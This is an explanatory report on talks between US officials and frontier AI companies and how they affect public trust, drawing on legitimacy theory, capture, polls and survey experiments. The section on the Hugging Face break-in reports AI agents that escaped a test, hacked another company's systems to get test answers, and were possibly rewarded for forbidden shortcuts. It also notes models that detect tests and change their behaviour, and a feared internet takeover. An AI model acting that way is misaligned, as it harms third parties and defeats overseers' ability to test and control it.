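# Dialogue between governments and frontier AI companies, and its effect on public trust

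## What public-private dialogue is and how it could change public trust

Public-private dialogue is organised, repeated exchange between government officials and companies that aims to shape policy or the companies' conduct. Since 2023, US federal and state officials have used it to deal with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which only a handful of companies build. Officials have gathered public pledges from these companies, invited written comments on policy and tested models before release. In September 2026, six companies signed a nonbinding White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Supporters expect such talks to reassure the public that someone accountable is overseeing the companies, while critics expect the public to see the companies as writing their own rules.

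### Origins in development policy

Public-private dialogue has its own manuals, which come from work on developing economies. *The Public-Private Dialogue Handbook* (Herzberg and Wright, 2006), published by the World Bank, the UK Department for International Development and the OECD, was written for people who wanted to improve conditions for private business. The Center for International Private Enterprise (CIPE), a Washington organisation that supports business associations abroad, hosts the handbook online with a slightly earlier charter. According to CIPE's *Why a handbook on public-private dialogue?*, participants from 30 countries drew up the charter at a Paris workshop in February 2006, and the handbook is based on its principles. Herzberg and Sisombat (2016) later issued an updated version in *State of Play*.

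CIPE's *Charter of Good Practice in using Public Private Dialogue* mostly recommends a mandate, balanced membership, openness and follow-up. A formal mandate makes a dialogue more credible and more likely to continue, but it is never enough on its own. Organisers should agree openly on who takes part, be open with the press, and measure conditions at the start so that they can later check what the talks achieved. *Structure and participation*, the CIPE handbook's chapter on membership, gives more specific advice. Organisers should publish the criteria for joining and keep minutes that record each commitment, its deadline and any disagreement, ideally signed by the parties. According to the chapter, a narrow range of participants raises the risk of capture by special interests, yet one of its suggestions is to start with business alone and add labour unions and civil society groups once the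 dialogue has earned trust.

This advice applies only partly to AI, because it comes from work that judged success largely by what business gained. *Public-Private Dialogue* (Bettcher, Herzberg and Nadgrodkiewicz, 2015) cites an evaluation of 30 dialogues that counted more than 400 reforms and about $400 million in private sector savings. Cambodia's forum, whose plenary sessions the prime minister chaired on national television, produced a lower port fee and a tax holiday for garment makers. Officials who talk to AI companies sometimes want to restrain them, and a company's savings would be little evidence that they had succeeded. The trust that the manuals promise is also mainly between officials and business people, who come to understand each other by meeting regularly. Citizens who were never at the meetings may not share it. AI talks also concern a single industry, and according to the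 charter, participants in single-industry dialogues are more likely to seek private favours from the state.

Bettcher and colleagues define public-private dialogue as "structured, participatory, and inclusive". This is too narrow because it would exclude a closed series of meetings between a cabinet secretary and three chief executives, which is the kind of dialogue people worry about. The broader definition covers exchanges with or without the public present.

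### Forms of dialogue with AI companies

Dialogue between governments and AI companies takes six main forms, which the table lists from least to most binding on the company.

| Form | What it asks of the company | What outsiders can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Private meeting | Attendance | Little, unless someone discloses it |
| Comment docket | Nothing, though the company may file its views | Most of the comments |
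| Voluntary commitment | To keep a public promise that carries no legal penalty of its own | The promise, less often the proof that the company kept it |
| Testing agreement | To let government examiners study a model, often before release | That the agreement exists, and whatever findings the parties publish |
| Jointly written standard | To follow rules it helped to write, once a law, contract or customer requires them | The final text and sometimes the drafts |
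| Talks backed by legal powers | To answer questions or change its conduct, because refusal can bring a subpoena or a lawsuit | Court filings and settlements, seldom the negotiation |

A comment docket is the public file in which a federal agency collects written views. When an agency proposes a binding rule, the law generally requires it to invite comments and consider them before deciding. An agency can also open a docket just to ask for information. Even this public file can be incomplete. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) studied 40 federal dockets on AI for *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* and had to file public records requests for 146 comments that agencies had not made available.

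Dialogue that binds companies more is not necessarily more open to the public. Almost anyone can read the docket, though it binds no company. An attorney general's settlement talks may change a product used by millions without anyone outside the talks knowing what either side offered.

States can pass safety and consumer laws, set conditions on the AI they buy, and sue through their attorneys general. The federal government can do all of this nationally. It can also control exports, test models using classified expertise, and override state law (preemption).

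### Kinds of trust and sources of legitimacy

"Public trust" can mean several attitudes. Trust in AI is confidence that the technology works and does no serious harm. Trust in AI companies is confidence in the people who build and sell it. Trust in government is confidence that officials are competent and act in good faith. A decision has perceived legitimacy when people believe that it came from a proper process and deserves acceptance, even if they dislike it. A person can hold one of these attitudes without the others. For example, a nurse may use a chatbot every day, doubt the company behind it, have a low opinion of Congress, and still accept a testing rule because independent scientists wrote it in public.

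The political scientist Fritz Scharpf divided the sources of legitimacy into input and output, and Vivien Schmidt added throughput, which lies between the two. Schmidt (2019), in *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?*, describes the three as follows.

- **Input** is citizens' participation and the government's responsiveness to them, chiefly through elections. For an AI rule, it matters whether residents or the people they elected had a say.
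- **Throughput** is the quality of the process: whether officials work competently, answer for what they do, share information, and stay open to a wide range of groups.
- **Output** is what the policy delivers. For AI that would include fewer accidents and less misuse, along with benefits that reach people.

Schmidt argues that good results and wide participation can each make up for weakness in the other. Good process cannot make up for weakness in either, but bad process can undermine both. For example, the European Commission under Jacques Santer resigned in 1999 over charges of nepotism and abusive contracting, and the scandal obscured its achievements on enlarging the EU.

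Talks between officials and companies are nearly all throughput, meaning the process of governing. If Schmidt is right, well-run talks should add little legitimacy by themselves, but badly run ones should reduce it considerably. Schmidt developed the scheme for the EU, where voters are far removed from most decisions, so it may apply less well to the US, where people elect their president and legislators more directly. But Schmidt also thinks process matters most in bureaucracies whose results stay uncertain for a long time. AI testing fits that description, since the public sees nothing happen when examiners find a dangerous flaw and the company repairs it.

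Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, take accountability to involve giving information, discussing it, and possible rewards or sanctions. They add that the virtues of good process can conflict, and that including too many participants of one kind, such as business, may do harm. Older theories assumed that overseers can independently evaluate what they oversee, and Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, makes this condition explicit. Recent models can detect a test and adjust their behaviour, so an official with full access may still be misled. The experiments in *When does transparency generate legitimacy* suggest that a careful explanation after a closed decision can also help, so openness need not mean broadcasting every meeting.

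### Why dialogue might reassure people, and why it might alarm them

The hopeful prediction is popular with people who take part in such talks. In FTI Consulting's *Public-Private Dialogue Will Ensure Stability in a High-Tech World* (2024), a consultant at the firm expects cooperation between government and business to produce guardrails for each industry and, in the end, trust. Spelled out, the reasoning needs these steps:

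1. Citizens cannot judge for themselves whether a frontier model is safe.
2. Officials can judge, if companies give them access and they have the skill to use it.
3. Officials can get a company to change or delay a model that worries them.
4. Citizens learn that officials looked and, where necessary, acted.
5. Citizens believe that those officials work for them.

If all five hold, trust should rise. But officials who test a model in secret may have all the access and influence they need, and citizens who never hear of the test have no reason to feel reassured. Citizens who already distrust the government may feel worse when they learn it is involved.

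What people hope consultation will do also differs from what companies use it for. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, read 56 guidance documents on responsible AI and found that their writers expected involving outsiders to build trust and allow public scrutiny. The 130 AI practitioners they surveyed mostly described involving outsiders for commercial purposes, such as providing value to customers and complying with the law. Most of the sample came from a general recruitment platform and is unlikely to have included many frontier developers, so the survey shows a tendency in the software business and nothing specific to talks with governments.

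The gloomy prediction starts from the same ignorance on the public's part and goes another way:

1. Companies know far more about their models than officials do.
2. Officials therefore lean on companies for facts, advice and draft rules.
3. Each company has a great deal at stake in a rule, while each citizen has little and seldom follows the matter.
4. The rules come to suit the companies, especially those already in the room.
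5. Citizens hear of the meetings and conclude that companies are regulating themselves.

Regulatory capture occurs when an agency serves the industry it oversees rather than the public. In the classic argument, *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler proposed that industries as a rule acquire regulation and that it works mainly to their benefit. On this view, industries most want regulation that keeps out new rivals. One of Stigler's examples is the weight limits placed on trucks that competed with railways. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to a payload of 7,000 pounds if they served two or more railway stations, and so competed with trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds if they served only one. An AI counterpart would be a safety rule so expensive to meet that only the largest developers could stay in business.

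Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture". His thesis is also probably too sweeping. A generally admiring essay in ProMarket lists his line about industries acquiring regulation as its leading example of overclaiming. Still, there are reasons to take the risk of capture seriously with AI. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) is one of several legal analyses that tie capture to fast innovation, an information gap between industry and regulator, and concentrated resources, and AI has all of these.

 

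*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that regulatory capture can happen without corruption. Besides AI companies, lawyers, universities, media companies and the healthcare industry might also try to influence a regulator in their favor, because AI threatens their positions.

Evidence from comment dockets suggests a smaller problem than the theory predicts. Tran and colleagues analysed 2,664 comments and found that, at equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups supplied more research and legal sources. They saw little sign that comments alone let industry overwhelm officials with technical material, but private meetings leave no comparable record to analyse. The researchers also excluded 10,452 short submissions, 8,327 of them from individuals, so their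 result describes organised commenters better than ordinary residents.

People may suspect capture in a fair process that they cannot see into, or be unconcerned while an industry quietly gets its way. Higher trust is therefore worth having only where officials and companies deserve it. In CIPE's *Benefits, risks and lifespan of PPDs*, another chapter of the handbook, Herzberg and Wright warn that bad dialogue can supply "a veneer of legitimacy for bad policies". If residents stop worrying because a company signed a pledge that it then ignores, the dialogue has harmed them, and a fall in trust would have served them better.

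### Two meanings of "out of control"

People who call AI "out of control" may mean that companies are racing to release stronger models, and that no person or public body has both the knowledge to tell when they should stop and the authority to make them.

They may also mean the government's part in it. Officials can make secret deals, or coerce a company by threatening its contracts over an unrelated dispute. They can also be erratic, reversing their demands within months. Herzberg and Wright describe milder versions of the last problem: a dialogue that depends on one person can collapse when that person loses interest, and one closely associated with a party may not survive a change of administration.

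Reducing public concern about unchecked AI companies can increase concern about government power, and vice versa. An official who can halt a release with a phone call does restrain the company, but if citizens don't know the reasons for the call, they have a new power to fear. If the government keeps its distance to avoid that fear, the companies are unchecked again.

Four questions make it possible to compare particular cases on both counts:

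- **Who was in the room?** The answer should cover small developers, independent researchers and residents as well as the largest companies, and whether they could influence anything.
- **What could the public see?** An announcement, a full text, test results and a record of who asked for what are very different amounts of information.
- **What changed as a result?** Officials may acknowledge advice without taking it. Tran and colleagues cite a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text.
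- **What is known about trust?** A claim that talks have built trust needs a measurement among people outside them, preferably before and after, and it has to specify whether the trust is in AI, the companies, the government or the decision itself.

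## Why AI development looks out of control to many Americans

In July 2026, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, admitted that its AI models had broken into another company's computers during a test. By the end of September, the public had also learned that OpenAI staff had seen warning signs beforehand, and the head of Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, had called for the whole industry to slow down. People who already suspected that nobody could stop these companies now had an example to point to.

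### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. On 16 July it announced that AI agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks on their own, had got into some of its systems. It did not yet know whose model was responsible, as the programmer Simon Willison noted in a chronology of the affair. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) said the models were its own and called the break-in "an unprecedented cyber incident". Its staff had been testing how well several models could find and exploit security weaknesses, and had turned off safeguards that protect the public versions for the test. The models got out of the test environment, identified Hugging Face as a possible source of the test's answers, and broke in to get them.

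In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), acknowledged that the incident hurt no one and did minimal economic damage, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, behaving equally badly, could take over the entire internet. That is one executive's judgement, and others described the incident more calmly. *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story, reports that some researchers thought it misleading to say the AI had gone "rogue", since it was working on a goal that humans had set. They have a point, but it is not very comforting, because the people who set the goal did not intend the models to leave the test and failed to stop them in time.

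OpenAI had chances to act before its agents broke out. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026), an Axios article, summarises the technical report that the company published on 26 August. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity, but the people on call let the test continue. About a month earlier, an internal team had seen agents going online without permission. OpenAI conceded that some of these early signs could have led it to respond sooner. It also found that its training may have accidentally rewarded models for getting around obstacles by forbidden means.

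*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (The New York Times, 2026) reports that two employees emailed top executives months before the break-in, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. OpenAI responded that it was committed to safety and acted promptly on reported problems. The story depends partly on unnamed employees, though the reporters saw the emails. As the newspaper describes them, the emails were about monitoring in general and did not predict this break-in.

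Within a week of Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI disclosed that its own models were involved. It posted updates and asked two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study the models' behaviour and publish their findings. But its statement of 21 July did not mention the June alert. The public learned of the alert five weeks later, and a month after that learned of the emails from a newspaper. Someone following the news would have found each account less complete than it had first seemed. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, praised OpenAI's cooperation but thought the incident proved that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety.

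Sabin reported that Anthropic and Meta also said within weeks that their models had hacked real systems during tests. OpenAI paused some of its work and delayed its next model while it reconsidered its safety practices, and state attorneys general began asking questions. The pause is evidence that these companies can slow down to some extent, but it came only after the break-in, and citizens had no way to judge whether it was long enough.

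### Calls for a slower pace

Public alarm about the speed of AI development began before anyone outside the companies involved knew about the incident. On 9 July, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that in 2025 had predicted dire outcomes from AI, proposed delaying superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). On 11 July, hundreds of people marched through San Francisco from OpenAI's headquarters to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Hunter's *Photos* (2026) shows banners reading "Stop the AI race" and "Pause AI". Hugging Face announced the break-in five days after the march.

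On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a public statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), according to Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026). The list later grew to 1,171 names and included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools that a slowdown would need, so that the option existed. ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN wire story, described them as urging the government to slow AI development, a stronger request than the one they made.

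Their argument can be set out in three steps:

1. AI companies may be close to automating AI research, after which models could improve faster than people can understand or control them.
2. Each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.
3. Nobody has the technical means or the institutions to slow everyone down together.

The third step matters most for public trust because more than a thousand insiders agreed with what protesters had been saying, that nobody was in control of the AI race. Their statement gives automated research as the reason and does not mention the Hugging Face incident, so it is weak evidence that the incident changed their minds.

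In September, calls to slow AI development became blunter. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Pachocki's view that no lab had solved alignment (getting models to do what their developers intend) and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. A few days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026). Joe Benton, who had left an Anthropic safety team, wrote that safety researchers felt their companies were trapped, because if one stopped, less conscientious people would take its place.

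Amodei published his essay on 12 September. He gave two reasons for slowing down: AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and the Hugging Face incident had shown how badly a group of agents could behave. He proposed three measures:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company would give outside examiners the kind of continuing access that employees have, so that they could check whether it kept its safety promises. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
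- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking that everyone complied.

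Sam Altman of OpenAI soon promised to accept embedded evaluators too, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right".

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but asked why the industry should police itself. Anthropic was ahead of its competitors at the time and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position might gain from an agreement that fixed the pace of development for everyone, much as the railways in Stigler's example gained from limits on trucks. ABC News noted that critics had also dismissed earlier warnings as a way to make the products sound exciting.

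These suspicions are a good reason to want someone other than the companies to write the terms of any slowdown, but they don't justify dismissing the danger, because a warning can be both self-serving and correct. Coxon's and Benton's departures are also hard to explain as marketing, since neither still had a product to sell.

Amodei wrote that society "must have a say" in how people use AI, and that a slower pace would leave time for public debate. Yet the three measures give roles to companies, evaluators and governments, and none to residents. His later essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), moved a little closer to democratic control by outlining principles for legislation, including testing, audits and speed limits on AI that improves itself. He still thought stopping or pausing development was neither feasible nor desirable. The people who carried the "Pause AI"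 banner past his company's offices would presumably disagree, so people who appear to agree on slowing down want some very different things.

### What Americans tell pollsters about AI

People who march or sign open letters care unusually strongly, so their numbers are a bad measure of general opinion. *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026) reports that only about two dozen people came when protesters gathered again in the city on 17 September. That rally was on a Thursday morning outside a software conference, while the July march was on a Saturday, so the lower turnout is little evidence that people there had stopped worrying.

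Surveys of randomly chosen adults are a better guide. The AP-NORC Center, run by the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago, questioned 2,140 adults across the country from 24 to 28 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) gives the main results, which have a margin of error of plus or minus 2.9 percentage points. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast, a new AP-NORC* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) adds figures and interviews with respondents.

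| Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Speed of AI development in the US | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Keeping AI under human control, as a government priority | About 8 in 10 call it extremely or very important |
| Protecting US workers, as a government priority | About 8 in 10 |
| Promoting technological innovation, as a government priority | About half |
| Competing with China, as a government priority | Slightly fewer than for innovation |
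| President Trump's handling of AI | 31% approve, 67% disapprove |
| Party that would handle AI better | 23% Democrats, 21% Republicans, 39% neither |

Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say that AI was developing too fast, by 76% to 54%. The Republican majority is narrow, and the margin of error is wider for one party's supporters than for the whole sample. Similar shares of both parties wanted the government to keep AI under human control, protect workers and promote innovation. They differed more over the environment and competition with other countries. A politician who promised to keep humans in control of AI would therefore annoy few voters in either party, though the details of the policy might meet more opposition.

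People who say AI development is "too fast" may have different fears. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, complained that the government was letting companies do whatever they wanted. A testing programme that made models safer would not protect Theusch's job, and might bring the trucks sooner by making people more willing to use them. The 64% is therefore an upper limit on the share of people who think development is too fast because nobody controls the companies.

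The wording of a poll question can also make public alarm look larger or smaller. Suppose 70% of respondents said they were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. That figure would include both people who are terrified and people who think the danger is small but worth some concern. A poll that asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction, and counted only those who thought it probable, could produce a much lower number.

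The wording of AP-NORC's list of priorities has a similar effect, because respondents rated each item separately and could call them all very important. If about 80% rated human control highly and about half rated innovation highly, at least three in ten must have rated both highly. A real rule might make them choose between the two, for example by delaying a useful medical model for six months while examiners tested it. The survey is much better evidence of what people want the government to care about than of what they would give up for it.

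International surveys have generally found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America more nervous. The European Union has had a general law on AI since 2024, while the US Congress has passed nothing comparable. That Europeans are nervous too suggests that having regulation is not enough to calm people. The comparison is rough, because countries also differ in wealth, the kinds of jobs people do and how the news covers AI.

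### Did the summer's events change opinion?

Two-thirds of Americans said in the AP-NORC survey that AI was moving too fast, but the survey cannot show whether that summer's events led them to this view. Its interviews took place after AI agents broke into a company and after the warnings in the employees' statement and Amodei's essay, so it has no earlier results from the same summer for comparison. The respondents may have held the same views in May. Even a rise between two surveys would not identify the cause, because job losses, data centres and the midterm election campaign were also in the news.

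Neither The New York Times' story about the ignored emails nor the White House accord can explain the unease in the AP-NORC survey, because interviews ended on 28 September and the story was published and the accord signed the next day. For the same reason, the 31% approval of Trump's handling of AI doesn't measure opinion of the accord. To find out whether the accord reassured people, researchers could put the same questions to a similar sample later and compare the answers with September's, though several months of other news would separate the two surveys.

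A better test would have been to survey the same people about AI before and after the incident, and compare those who had heard of it with those who had not. The comparison would still be imperfect, because people who follow AI news differ from people who don't.

### Wanting oversight from a government they distrust

About 8 in 10 adults want the government to make human control of AI a high priority, yet 67% disapprove of how the president is dealing with AI. If both figures are right, at least 47% of adults hold both views. This may look inconsistent, and there are several possible explanations.

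A change of president seems unlikely to resolve Americans' distrust of the government on AI, which was also widespread under the previous administration. *How the US Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (Pew Research Center, 2025) reports a survey of 5,410 adults from August 2024, when Joe Biden was president, in which 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. In addition, 39% of adults trust neither party on AI. The simplest explanation for the distrust is still that people dislike the current officeholders and have nothing against government oversight itself. Trump had resisted slowing AI down, arguing that China would gain an advantage, and many of those who disapproved may have wanted a different president to do more. The people who distrusted the government in 2024 may also have differed from those who did in 2026, since supporters of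 each party tend to lose faith in government when the other side runs it.

A second explanation, and the best supported, is that people distrust the government because they expect it to do too little. In the same Pew survey, 58% were more worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and only 21% that it would go too far. Stewart, the science teacher, fits this description, since she complained that Trump was not regulating the companies. Someone like her can, without contradiction, want a strong overseer and have no confidence that she has one.

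People may also turn to the government because they trust companies about as little and can at least vote a government out. In Pew's survey, 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, close to the 62% who doubted the government. This explanation is plausible, but the figures don't show people's reasons, and someone who doubts both might prefer a third option, such as independent scientists.

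The AP-NORC questions covered the president and the two parties, so they don't measure trust in government agencies or their staff. Someone who trusts neither party, or dislikes a president's social media posts, may still trust a state agency, a laboratory of government scientists, or a government engineer who tests AI models.

If people mainly fear that officials will do too little, news that officials and AI companies get along well may make them more suspicious. They would want to hear that officials had made a company do something it didn't want to do. That news would alarm people who fear government overreach. Pew found fewer of them, but they still make up a fifth of American adults, or more than 50 million people.

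## Experiments on whether consultation raises trust

News that officials are talking with AI companies could reassure people or make them more suspicious, and an ordinary poll cannot show which. Political scientists instead use experiments that vary who takes part in a decision and measure what ordinary people then think of it. Nobody appears to have run one on talks between a government and AI companies. Most existing experiments deal with matters such as food packaging, sugary drinks and refugee shelters, so they are indirect evidence about AI.

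### How a survey experiment works

Researchers write several versions of a short account of how officials reached a decision. The versions differ only in a few details, such as whom the officials consulted. Each participant reads one version, chosen at random, and then rates the decision and how officials made it.

If a poll found that people who had heard of a public hearing trusted their government more than people who hadn't, the hearing might have raised their trust. But trusting people may also pay more attention to what the government does, which could explain the result even if the hearing changed nothing. In an experiment, researchers randomly choose who reads about the hearing, so both groups contain about the same share of trusting people, conservatives and newspaper readers. If the groups are large and their average trust ratings differ by more than chance would explain, reading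 about the hearing caused the difference.

Some researchers run conjoint experiments, in which they vary several details at once, each independently of the others. They estimate each detail's effect by averaging over the rest.

Most of these experiments measure perceived legitimacy by whether people think the procedure was fair and whether they accept the decision. Both differ from trust in the government or in a company.

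### Which interest groups officials consult

In *Stakeholder consultations and the legitimacy of regulatory decision‐making*, Beyers and Arras (2020) showed each of 2,138 Belgian citizens one of five versions of a newspaper article. They also recruited 228 company leaders from the food, packaging, retail and hospitality industries. Every version described an invented proposal by the European Environment Agency for organic packaging on all food, which would reduce pollution but cost producers and shoppers money. Only the account of the consultation varied. The table gives the average acceptance of the procedure on a scale from 0 to 1.

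| Whom the agency consulted | Citizens | Company leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| A committee of business groups | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| A committee of consumer groups | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Anyone who wished to respond | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| A committee of business and consumer groups | 0.51 | 0.44 |

Citizens rated a business-only committee no higher than no consultation at all. They rated the mixed committee highest, although the researchers had expected them to prefer the open consultation. This may be because readers knew exactly who sat on the committee, whereas an open call might draw responses only from business. Company leaders also rated the mixed committee highest, but there were too few of them to be sure that they preferred it to a business-only one.

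The consultation did not make either group more willing to accept the packaging rule itself. Citizens' acceptance averaged about 0.71 whichever version they read. Beyers and Arras suggest that most citizens may have liked the rule too much to care how the agency arrived at it. Right-wing citizens, who liked it less, were much more accepting if they approved of the procedure. Among the most right-wing, predicted acceptance was 0.80 for those who thought highly of the procedure and 0.36 for those who thought poorly of it. This comparison is weaker evidence because the experiment did not randomly assign approval of the procedure. People may rate a procedure more highly because they like the decision it produced.

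The score for consulting nobody may also be unusually low, because that version of the article told readers that neither business nor consumer groups had taken part. This statement was added after a pilot in which the article did not mention consultation and many readers complained that they could not answer the questions. Officials who consult nobody seldom announce it, so the gain from consulting may be smaller in practice.

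Rasmussen and Reher (2022), in *(Inequality in) Interest Group Involvement and the Legitimacy of Policy Making*, ran a larger experiment that included Americans. In 2019 they questioned about 3,000 adults in each of the UK, Germany and the United States about two imaginary decisions, one on tax cuts for makers of hybrid cars and one on limits to sugar in drinks. In the American version, Congress had held a hearing. It had invited business groups and cause groups (environmental or consumer organisations) in equal numbers, more of one than the other, or neither. People rated the fairness of the process on a five-point scale. Compared with a hearing that had equal numbers, the average rating was:

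- 0.33 points lower when cause groups outnumbered business groups
- 0.49 points lower when business groups outnumbered cause groups
- 0.95 points lower when Congress invited neither

A hearing tilted towards business had about half the benefit of a balanced one. The benefit fell by a further 0.13 points if business groups also got the policy they wanted and cause groups did not. Giving cause groups their preferred policy did not clearly make up for inviting fewer of them. People objected most to business dominance if they saw business groups as much richer than cause groups and less representative of society. Those who thought the two kinds of group were alike in these respects hardly minded which one dominated.

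It is less clear whether consulting only business is worse than consulting nobody. In Belgium it made no difference. Rasmussen and Reher found that a business-heavy hearing did better than no hearing, but theirs still included some cause groups. They also describe an earlier experiment by Bernauer and Gampfer, who asked Americans and Indians about climate negotiations and found that including only business groups lowered legitimacy more than including neither business nor cause groups. A later experiment in Germany and the UK had a similar result, but it could have been due to chance. Most likely, consulting only business helps officials little and sometimes hurts them, while including even a visible minority of other groups helps.

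The nearest equivalent to the business-only committee in AI policy is a closed meeting between officials and a few chief executives. If Americans react to such a meeting as Belgians did to the committee, announcing one would not improve the White House's perceived fairness.

### Letting citizens take part

Officials can also involve citizens directly, through a referendum or a deliberative forum. In a deliberative forum, a group of residents, ideally chosen to mirror the population, learns about an issue, discusses it and makes recommendations. *Process vs. Outcome?* (Werner and Marien, 2020) analysed twelve experiments from the Netherlands and Sweden with 5,352 participants in total.

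In one experiment, 796 Dutch adults watched a short animated film about a town deciding whether to open a centre for 150 Syrian refugees. In some versions, 40 residents chosen by lot debated the plan and the town did what most of them wanted. In others, the mayor and councillors decided alone. Several of the Swedish experiments compared politicians' decisions with referendums. Two gave school classes real money, about $290 on average, and varied how each class decided whether to donate it to Doctors Without Borders or spend it on a party.

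In all twelve experiments, people rated the process as fairer when citizens took part, even if they disliked the result. Participation raised fairness ratings by 0.07 to 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. The appendix to *Process vs. Outcome?* shows that getting the outcome they wanted raised people's ratings by 0.04 to 0.38. The outcome had the larger effect in eight of the twelve experiments, even though people were asked about the process.

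In the most representative Swedish sample, 1,001 adults whom a survey company selected at random, participation raised fairness ratings by 0.20 among people who lost but by only 0.06 among people who won, who were fairly content anyway. The effect of participation did not clearly differ between winners and losers in the other experiments, so this pattern may not be general.

Who is consulted can affect people's rating of the process more than whether they support the outcome. In Rasmussen and Reher's experiment, moving from strong opposition to strong support for the outcome raised the rating by about 0.65 points. That is more than the rating fell when business dominated the hearing, but less than it fell when neither kind of group was invited.

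### When officials ignore the advice

Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022), in *Scaling Up?*, tested what happens when officials reject a forum's advice, which is rarely binding. They asked 1,309 Irish adults whether Ireland should introduce a basic income of €200 a week, then told each of them that the decision had gone against their wishes. The accounts varied in whether a forum had considered the plan, what it had recommended, and whether parliament or a referendum had made the final decision. The table shows the effects on a scale from 0 to 10.

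| Feature of the process | Fairness | Acceptance of the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Forum whose advice prevailed, compared with no forum | +0.96 | +0.58 |
| Forum whose advice lost, compared with no forum | +0.45 | +0.14, which may be chance |
| Referendum, compared with a vote in parliament | +1.49 | +1.17 |

Ignoring the forum erased about half of the gain in fairness and most of the gain in acceptance, but officials were no worse off than if they had never held one. Whether politicians or voters overruled the forum made no clear difference. The gains came from people with little trust in politicians, the group a government worried about trust would most want to reach.

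The experiment's design makes the effect of ignoring advice hard to measure exactly. Every participant was on the losing side, so the forum had disagreed with the participant whenever officials followed its advice and agreed with the participant whenever they ignored it. Some people may have found defeat easier to accept when a group of ordinary citizens had studied the question and disagreed with them than when such a group had supported them. The difference between the two rows therefore reflects both whether officials followed the advice and whether the forum agreed with the participant.

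Outside experiments, governments often ignore the advice they receive. Germann and colleagues note that the French government rejected 53% of the proposals from its citizens' convention on climate and changed or watered down another 37%. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) examined how the US, Australia and Colombia had invited public comments on AI. It concluded that the process was unlikely to build trust because officials were not listening and responding to what people said. The paper judged the procedure and did not measure trust, but its conclusion fits the Irish results.

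People may mind a decision against them less if they can see why others disagree with them. In a small experiment with 181 participants, Fulay (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, used an AI interviewer to collect personal experiences related to policy questions and displayed them beside predicted support for each policy. People who explored the display rated decisions as more legitimate, although every decision went against their own preference. Details of how officials reached a decision seem to help less. In the earlier work that Beyers and Arras review, such details often made no difference and sometimes did harm.

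### Who should govern AI

The best recent experiment on AI itself is about who should write the rules. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 Americans, in December 2025. Each person compared nine pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Each proposal aimed at either safety or innovation, came from either government authorities or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally.

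People chose a proposal about 12 percentage points more often if it aimed at safety, but only about 3 points more often if it came from the government. Americans shared both preferences. For AI in the workplace, participants across the seven countries had no clear preference between governments and firms.

Whether a government or a company had written the rules changed participants' choices by only three points. The order of the proposals on the screen, which has nothing to do with AI, had about four times as much influence. Participants chose the first proposal 56% of the time and the other 44%, a gap of 12 points. Because the order was random, this habit does not distort the results.

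On these figures, people would on average prefer a safety rule written by technology firms to an innovation rule written by the government. They may still mind companies writing the rules, though. The experiment told participants what each proposal was for. In real life, people have to guess whether a company's rule is really meant to keep them safe, and one of the few clues they have is that a company wrote it.

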